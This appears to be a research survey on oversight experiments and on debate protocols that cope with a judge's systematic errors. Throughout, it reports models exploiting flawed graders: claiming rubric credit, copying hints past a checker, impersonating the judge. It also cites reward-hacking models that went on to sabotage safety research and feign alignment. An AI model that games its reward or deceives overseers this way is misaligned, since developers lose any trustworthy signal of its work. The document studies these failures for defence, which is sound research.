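For step 1, the experimenters write a grader that accepts every correct answer but also accepts any answer in a particular confident format. If the student uses this format for 4% of its answers before training, and half of those are wrong, the grader wrongly accepts 2% of the student's answers and is 98% accurate.

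For step 2, the experimenters tell the student in the system prompt that answers in this format always get full marks. They can check that it understands by showing it some answers and asking which ones the grader would accept.

In step 3, they train one copy of the student on R*, another on R, and a third on R with an oversight method. If the copy trained on R alone starts to use the format every time, its reward is 100% whether or not its answers are right, so training no longer encourages it to solve the problems. It might still score 50% on R* in step 4. The grader's accuracy on its answers would then have fallen from 98% to 50%, even though the grader is the same.

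If the copy with the oversight method scores 74%, the method has recovered 24 of the 30 points lost by training on R alone, a fraction of 0.8. A method succeeds if it brings the student close to the ceiling when training on R alone leaves it far below. If the student does well on R alone, it never exploited the loophole, and the experiment hasn't tested the method. The method also can't rely on the experimenters' knowledge of the loophole. Stripping the format from every answer would fix this grader but wouldn't help with a human judge whose weaknesses nobody has listed. One team could plant the error, and a second team that doesn't know what it is could choose the method.

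A similar loophole has appeared without anyone planting it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model graded answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. During reinforcement learning, one student increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. After 600 steps, all eight of its answers received full rubric credit on 41.2% of questions. Some of those answers may have deserved it, but the researchers could no longer use the rubric score to tell them apart. They regraded the answers with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for every criterion, which they could do only because they had noticed the problem.

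### A checker that looks at two digits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, came closest to carrying out all four steps. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as a test on a program, supplies the reward.

Moya and colleagues' student had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the faulty checker tested only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and wrong digits before it, so copying the hint always earned the reward for a wrong answer. The hint gave the student a way to exploit the checker but didn't explain the flaw. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had also fine-tuned the student, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepts and 40% answers that it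 rejects.

After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the student's answers to test questions, and 2.2% were correct.

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers to find out which were correct. They then trained the student to make the audited wrong answers less likely, with an adjustment meant to keep the overall acceptance rate rising as fast as before. Under that constraint, wrong answers that the checker accepts can only be replaced by right ones. The student reached 97.2% correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. This is a large improvement, but it depends on checking a quarter of all accepted answers.

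#### Why the starting point matters

In simulations with a simpler learner, Moya and colleagues used an equally flawed checker each time but varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start of training. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, the share of correct answers rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The growth of q depends on two things. First, wrong answers that are already common get more reinforcement because the student gives them more often. Second, whatever the student learns that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted wrong answers even more. For example, correct answers might tend to sound more confident than rejected ones, and accepted wrong answers more confident still.

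If the learner has just one adjustable score for each of the three kinds of answer (correct, wrongly accepted and rejected), Moya and colleagues' formula simplifies to

rate of change of log(q / (1 − q)) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

so q grows only if it starts above one-half. In their simulations, where the learner's features linked the different kinds of answer, it also grew from 0.3. Telling a student about an exploit probably raises q at the start. That could turn a training run that would have improved the student into one that makes it worse.

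#### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on what developers can learn from training on R alone. The prompts, answers, verdicts and model weights would be the same if every accepted answer were correct, so a monitor with only this record can't detect that some are wrong. No correction based on this record can guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without also reducing the number of correct ones. This resembles Li and Cai's result that it may be impossible to tell from supervisors' labels which student beats its supervisor.

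An oversight method in step 3 therefore needs information about correctness from elsewhere, such as audits, correct labels for easy questions or knowledge the student already has. The proof allows for any pattern of right and wrong answers that the checker could have accepted. Someone who can already rule out some of these, perhaps because the student's pretraining makes them implausible, is in a better position.

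### Asking for the flawed behaviour

Telling the student about the errors can also be part of the remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on flawed examples after adding an instruction to each training prompt that requested or described the flaw. They kept the training answers the same and left the instruction out at test time. The model should then learn to show the flaw when the prompt calls for it and be less likely to show it otherwise. The added instruction works much like Bob's name in the experiments of Mallen and colleagues.

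They tried this on four tasks:

| Task | Flaw in the training examples | Added instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Solutions passed the visible test but didn't solve the problem | Asked for code that passes only that test | Two of four instructions gave more correct programs than the model wrote before training |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores | Stated this rule | The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue |
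| Greatest common divisors | The user's proposed answer was always right and the model praised it | Said that the user's answer was right | Most instructions of this kind reduced agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Replying to online posts | Persuasive replies were also abusive | Asked for a mean reply | Four of five instructions gave less abusive replies than a safety instruction added only at test time |

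The results depended on both the content and the wording of the instruction. Instructions unrelated to the flaw did much worse, as did instructions that named the wrong cue, such as one saying that reviews mentioning food score higher. In the divisor task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked well, but replacing "behave" with "respond" worked badly.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that, before training, produces the most flawed behaviour. In four of five tests, the amount of flawed behaviour an instruction produced predicted how well it protected the model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model had not been trained to follow instructions, so none of the instructions produced the flaw.

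The method requires the developer to know what the flaw is. A developer who knows this might prefer to correct R, but that may take far more work than adding a sentence to the prompt. In preliminary tests on two tasks, the protection weakened with longer training. Two of the six models also became more willing to behave badly when asked.

The protection may also be narrower than it looks. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant reduced this effect in standard tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained this way that still misbehaved when given certain harmless system prompts.

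These results complicate step 4 of Anthropic's proposal. In the restaurant task, the added instruction stated the false rule, which is much like explaining R's errors in a system prompt. If experimenters leave the explanation in when they score the student, they measure whether it exploits a flaw it has just read about. If they take it out, the student may do well because the explanation worked as an inoculation. They would need to score the student with the explanation, without it, and with other prompts.

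### Models told which exploits exist

Wichers and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the training data already contains the flawed answers. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is assigned), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, used reinforcement learning, so the model had to produce the exploits itself, though the researchers gave it hints about which ones existed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to exploit the reward also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were. Of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, inoculation prompting prevented this most reliably.

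Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so the reward could reject correct programs. The system prompt hinted at ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. By the end of training, the runs that had learned these exploits used them nearly 100% of the time.

Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of other kinds of misconduct into one score. One measure, for example, gave the model a chance to expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. The models that had learned to exploit the tests scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose prompts also said that exploiting the tests was acceptable learned the exploits too, but scored very close to models that had never learned them. But another group's replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested.

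Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning. They trained it on ordinary text mixed with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. As with the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted, the model adopted this view, defended it when challenged and judged its own exploits more favourably. But after the same reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had not seen the documents.

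The documents also made the model learn the exploits faster and more reliably. In nearly every run, the model was using the exploits after 10 to 15 training steps. Jose and Stastny attribute this both to what the documents taught the model about the exploits and to their favourable descriptions of them, so the effect of knowledge alone is unclear. These experiments measured how far misconduct spread, not how much programming ability the students lost, so they don't yield a PGR.

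### Students that found the errors themselves

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash student on problems similar to those in the AIME mathematics competition. RLAIF is a version of RLHF in which an AI system replaces the human judges. Here the judge was the less capable Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The researchers neither built errors into the judge nor described any to the student.

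The student's reward rose throughout training, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. Among other things, it learned to include text impersonating the judge or another participant. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such text, although nobody had told it that this would work.

With debate, a second copy of the student argued that each solution was wrong, and the judge read both sides. The student's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a student trained on the true reward. Kenton and colleagues say debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the student trained without debate. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems when it attempted them itself. If that counts as the supervisor's accuracy, the PGR is about 0.76 with debate and 0.56 without. A developer without correct answers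 couldn't identify these peaks, so it is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate.

A weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to be brief, was easier to exploit. Adding a rebuttal from the student partly offset this. The critic also needed a word limit, because in early trials it won almost every time by writing longer critiques.

Some exploitable errors may also be hard to describe in a prompt. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge grade-school maths without being shown any examples. The answers that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong solutions, with no obvious trick for an experimenter to describe.

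These experiments carry out different parts of the proposal:

| Experiment | Errors built in | What the student was told | Remedy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues | Yes | A wrong answer that the checker accepts | Audits | Correct answers |
| Jose and Stastny | Yes | Hints about exploits | Inoculation; synthetic documents | Misconduct on other tasks |
| Wichers and colleagues | In the training examples | The flaw, in inoculated runs only | Inoculation | Correct answers and flawed behaviour |
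| Kenton and colleagues | No, the judge's own | Nothing | Debate | Correct answers |

### Whether telling the student makes failure too easy

One objection is that a student who has been told about a loophole will use it, and might even take the explanation as a hint about what the developers want. An oversight method that works well in practice could then fail in the experiment, and developers might abandon it. Moya and colleagues' simulations support this concern, since the same checker helped or harmed the learner depending on how often the learner exploited it at the start. Burns and colleagues saw almost total failure when they wrote the supervisor's verdict into each prompt.

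The defence of telling the student how its supervisor errs is that a highly capable model would know its supervisors' habits anyway, so the explanation only gives today's models what later ones will have. Kenton and colleagues' student found its judge's weaknesses without help, which supports part of this argument. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This requires only that training rewards whatever gets past the reviewers, even if the system doesn't understand them.

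But the poor results of role-playing in *HACHIMI-II* suggest that today's models don't know human errors in detail. Students may therefore have to learn many of their supervisors' errors during training, which gives an oversight method some time to work. A student that has read an explanation of these errors knows them from the start, so the proposed test is probably harsher than training a current model would be.

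That harshness is useful for finding methods that developers can rely on. A method that works on a student who knows the loophole will probably also work on one who hasn't found it yet, whereas a failure is weaker evidence against the method. But a short explanation can make the test too easy. A developer could notice and correct an error that can be described in one sentence, and inoculation prompting needs such a description. A method that works on these errors might still fail on the ordinary wrong solutions that fool a judge.

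Experimenters could measure how much the explanation matters by training the same student on the same R with no explanation, a partial one and a full one. None of the reinforcement learning experiments described here did this. Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents came closest, but they changed the student's attitude to the exploits as well as its knowledge of them. If the student is equally far from the ceiling in all three cases, it can discover the errors unaided and the objection is much weaker. If it falls short only after a full explanation, the result is better evidence about a future, better-informed student than about the one in the experiment.

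## Debate with a judge who is wrong on an unknown share of questions

Experimenters who plant an error in a reward know where it is, but people who oversee a real system know only some of their own weaknesses. Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) suggests changing the rules of debate so that a false claim can't win because of judge errors that nobody has located. Irving helped invent debate as an oversight method and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, when he wrote it. His proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on some small share of questions.

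### The assumption about the judge

Theories of debate usually start from an ideal procedure, M, that would give a safe answer but takes too much work to run. M splits a question into smaller ones, splits those again and puts the smallest to a human judge, H. If every question splits into ten and the splitting goes five levels deep, the judge has 100,000 questions to answer. In a debate, the debaters instead pick one smaller question on which they disagree, then one part of that question, and so on, and the judge answers only the last one.

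M is safe only if it can cope with the judge's errors. Asking several times averages out random errors, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving considers this a lot to ask. He starts instead with a procedure that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or only random ones, and adds an assumption that he labels G:

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ

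Here the probability distribution μ gives how often each question comes up. If μ covers a million questions equally and ε is 1%, the judge may be wrong about as many as 10,000 of them, and G does not specify which. Irving hopes developers can use other means to deal with errors they have already located.

### Bob's power to overrule the judge

In Irving's version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. The names have nothing to do with those in the prompts of Mallen and colleagues. The added rule works like this:

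1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual until they reach a question for the judge.
3. If the question is in Bob's set, he can replace the judge's answer with any other. If it isn't, the judge's answer stands.

If Alice defends a false statement by steering the debate to questions that people get wrong, Bob can put those questions in his set and supply the right answers. G ensures that there are few enough to fit. But nobody checks Bob's replacements, so he can also overturn correct answers. Irving concludes that with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on an ε share of the questions.

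*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a robust argument with a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers on the subject support it. The judge assesses the papers one by one. Suppose there are 99 papers, μ gives those 99 questions equal weight, and ε is 10%, so Bob can change nine answers. If 66 papers support the claim, he can reduce the count only to 57, still a majority. If 50 do, changing one answer removes the majority. An argument in which every step has to be right also fails after one change.

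The rule therefore protects against false claims by making true ones harder to establish. Because the judge may also be wrong in Bob's favour on questions outside his set, Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument tolerates wrong answers on 2ε of the questions.

### A saved copy of Bob

The rule has a practical flaw. Bob's set has to say, for every question that might come up, whether he rejects the judge's answer, and no debater could write out such a list. Irving's solution is to let a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, stand in for the list:

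1. The debate begins with a question, and the developers save a copy of Bob.
2. They draw sample questions from μ and ask Cliff whether he would reject the judge's answer to each, to check that he doesn't reject too many.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a question for the judge, the developers restore Cliff from the saved copy and ask him about that question.
4. If Cliff rejects it, Bob sets the answer.

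Because Cliff starts from the same state each time, his decisions can't depend on how the debate is going. Alice and Bob both act after the copy exists, so both can predict what it will reject. The check in step 2 only counts rejections, so it doesn't require correct answers. With ε at 1% and 1,000 sample questions, a copy at the limit would reject about 10, give or take three, so one that rejected three times as many would stand out.

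Irving admits that Cliff must have thought through a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves to smaller questions might help, but Irving doesn't know how to do this. Different branches of an argument can lead to the same question for the judge, so there is no simple way to divide the permitted rejections among branches. Debaters with limited computing power could also use only sets of questions they can describe efficiently. Irving suspects that some useful guarantee would remain, but he isn't confident.

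### Which questions the share refers to

Irving calls his protocol misleading as stated, because it doesn't say what μ is. One option is the distribution of questions that people ordinarily answer. With a million such questions and ε at 1%, the judge may be wrong about 10,000. If a debate put 500 ordinary questions to the judge, about five answers would be wrong. But trained debaters may favour strange questions, and all 500 could be among the 10,000. The judge would then be wrong every time, although G would still be true.

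In principle, Bob could answer this by overruling the judge on all 500 questions, which would use only 500 of the 10,000 changes he is allowed. But he could do the same to 500 correct answers. Alice knows what Cliff will reject and can look for another argument, but she needs more arguments than Bob can spoil. If each argument uses 500 questions and needs every answer to be right, Bob can spoil it by changing one answer. A million questions provide at most 2,000 such arguments with no questions in common, so Bob has enough changes to spoil them all. With μ defined this way, he can stop nearly all true claims as well as false ones.

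The other option is to define μ as the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can observe this distribution, whereas they may not know the ordinary one. Bob could then change five answers in a debate with 500 questions, and an argument with some margin could withstand that. Developers would have to apply the limit to each debate separately. If they pooled 2,000 such debates, Bob would again have 10,000 changes and could use 500 of them to change every answer in one debate.

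But G is harder to believe under this definition. It now requires people to be right about 99% of the questions chosen by debaters who are trying to win, even as training changes which questions those are. A judge who is open to persuasion makes this worse, because each new wording of an argument is in effect another question.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with people's. Irving suggested two approaches. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and if developers also know μ, they can use the comparison to estimate ε. Alternatively, they can increase ε until the debates stop making progress on the work they care about, then reduce it a little, though Irving said this option "isn't amazing".

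The first option measures only the mistakes that the better-resourced team doesn't share. If ordinary judges are wrong on 3% of questions and the team catches two-thirds of those errors, developers will estimate ε at 2%. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who had time to research GPT-4's answers became more confident in wrong ones, so more effort doesn't reliably expose errors. Under the second option, ε is the highest error rate at which the debates stay useful, and people's actual error rate may be higher.

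Dai also asked which questions have arguments this robust. He imagined replacing the human judge with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that always correctly reports whether a computer program will stop or run for ever. Alice claims that a particular program stops. If μ covers all programs equally, the oracle's answers about only a tiny fraction of them are relevant to her claim, so Bob can reject all the relevant answers. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

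Dai noted that the objection depends on Bob choosing his set after he has seen the question, and Bob does so in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply dealt only with setting ε. Dai's example is extreme, but the calculation with 500 questions has the same cause, which is that the questions that matter to any one claim are a small part of everything people might be asked.

### Arguments with no critical step

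Robustness looks more achievable when the judge's errors are measured as a share of the questions a procedure asks. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives proofs for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judge's answers change. It suggests adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, though a majority vote can't correct a misconception that everyone shares.

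Li and colleagues build robustness into the rules of debate in a different way. Suppose Alice claims that most papers support a conclusion, and says that two-thirds of them do. If her claim is false, at most half do, so she has wrongly counted at least a quarter of her supporting papers. Bob can check one of the papers she counted at random, with at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement to challenge. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, one false statement could be enough to mislead, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

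The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to wrong answers, and it is 4 for the two-thirds majority. If the debate goes d levels deep, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, so developers have to repeat the debate roughly ρ^d times. For the two-thirds majority with 99 papers at each of three levels, that is about 64 repetitions, compared with some 970,000 questions for a complete check. An argument that tolerates errors in a fraction ε of its answers has a ρ of at most 1/ε. With a tolerance of 1%, ρ could be as high as 100, and three levels could take a million repetitions.

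Li and colleagues prove that, on every question, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Their protocol protects the debate from Alice's false statements, but it relies on the judge's answers at the end and doesn't correct the judge. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, a source of answers about which nothing else is known.

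Roger Dearnaley, in another comment on Irving's post, argued against treating human error as a black box. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes the mistakes in a chosen direction. G includes none of these effects. Dearnaley would like AI systems to study human error as part of learning what people value, but this only works if the systems are already well-intentioned enough to do the research honestly. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the institute's research agenda, treats how to design evaluations that limit the effects of biases, inattention and moral blind spots as an open question.

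### Human error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote one for a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre and sends back a paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims:

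- training has made the agent good at debate;
- being good at debate means giving correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes;
- continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use;
- the setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

The judge's errors threaten the second claim, which requires the ideal procedure M to give true answers. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they need limits only on systematic errors, one for the people and one for the AI model that simulates them during training. They suggest testing judges in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where correct answers exist. But they note that nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, that success in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers, and that people may have biases nobody has thought to look for.

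One improvement they suggest is letting debaters block kinds of claims that people are likely to misjudge. Bob's power to overrule the judge is a more precise version of this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests the narrower question of whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal where answers are checkable, so it leaves the second gap open.

The developers would also put the finished paper through several debates and use it only if it passed them all. Repeating the debates wouldn't catch a false paper that passes because of a shared misconception. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they don't think a strong argument is possible with current techniques.

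Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, has pointed out that biased judges can make M unsafe, and then it doesn't matter how well debate training reproduces M. His example is automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

### Errors with a common cause

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving and Buhl also worked on, develops that example. It considers AI agents that research whether the next, more capable system is safe. Much of this work consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one.

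Whole professions can be wrong together. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Physicists could correct their mistake by testing, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before they notice the error.

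Errors can also arise when people combine sound results. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the probability is one in ten.

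This is a problem for assumption G. Across ten such cases, a judge who accepts the shared assumption makes no mistakes in nine and gets all ten answers wrong in the tenth, so the average error rate is 10%. If ε is set to that average, Bob can change one answer out of ten. Alice's argument then looks robust because nine papers still support it, even though every answer is wrong in the bad case. Bob does better if the debate has identified the shared assumption and made it a separate question, because one change then removes the support for all ten papers. How well the rule works therefore depends on how the debaters divide up the claim.

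The same work finds two further weaknesses in existing debate protocols. First, the protocols assume that one person can judge each smaller question correctly, but experts may disagree about the answer. Splitting up a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Second, the protocols combine the answers by simple deduction, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another, sometimes in ways that don't show up when researchers compare papers two at a time.

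### Tests with judges who start out wrong

Nobody seems to have published a test of Bob's rule, with people or with an artificially wrong judge. The closest experiment is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and set up the comparison so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim that followed from the true or the false belief.

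Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer made no significant difference. Some judges then answered a different question on the same subject, and their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over, but the change was far from statistically significant. Among AI judges given no particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

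After debate, human judges were still wrong 42% of the time. To withstand that much error, an argument would need support from at least 91 of the 99 papers in the earlier example. But the researchers picked unfamiliar subjects and claims that many people would get wrong, and each judge decided the whole claim. Irving's rule applies to the smallest questions in a long argument, which should be easier. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, which may hint at what makes a question easier, though the samples were small.

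In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when groups of similar AI judges discussed a claim, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in groups of different AI models. Adding judges therefore doesn't reliably make an argument robust, especially if the judges are copies of one model.

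A direct test of the rule would need a simulated judge whose errors the experimenter plants and hides from the debaters. The judge could, for example, answer 1% of questions wrongly, either chosen at random or all on one subject. The experimenter would run the same debates with and without Bob's power to overrule the judge, and count the false claims that Alice wins and the true claims that she loses. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests suitable tasks, such as ones that experts can check but the judges cannot. The number of true claims lost would provide some of the evidence that Dai asked for about which questions have robust arguments.
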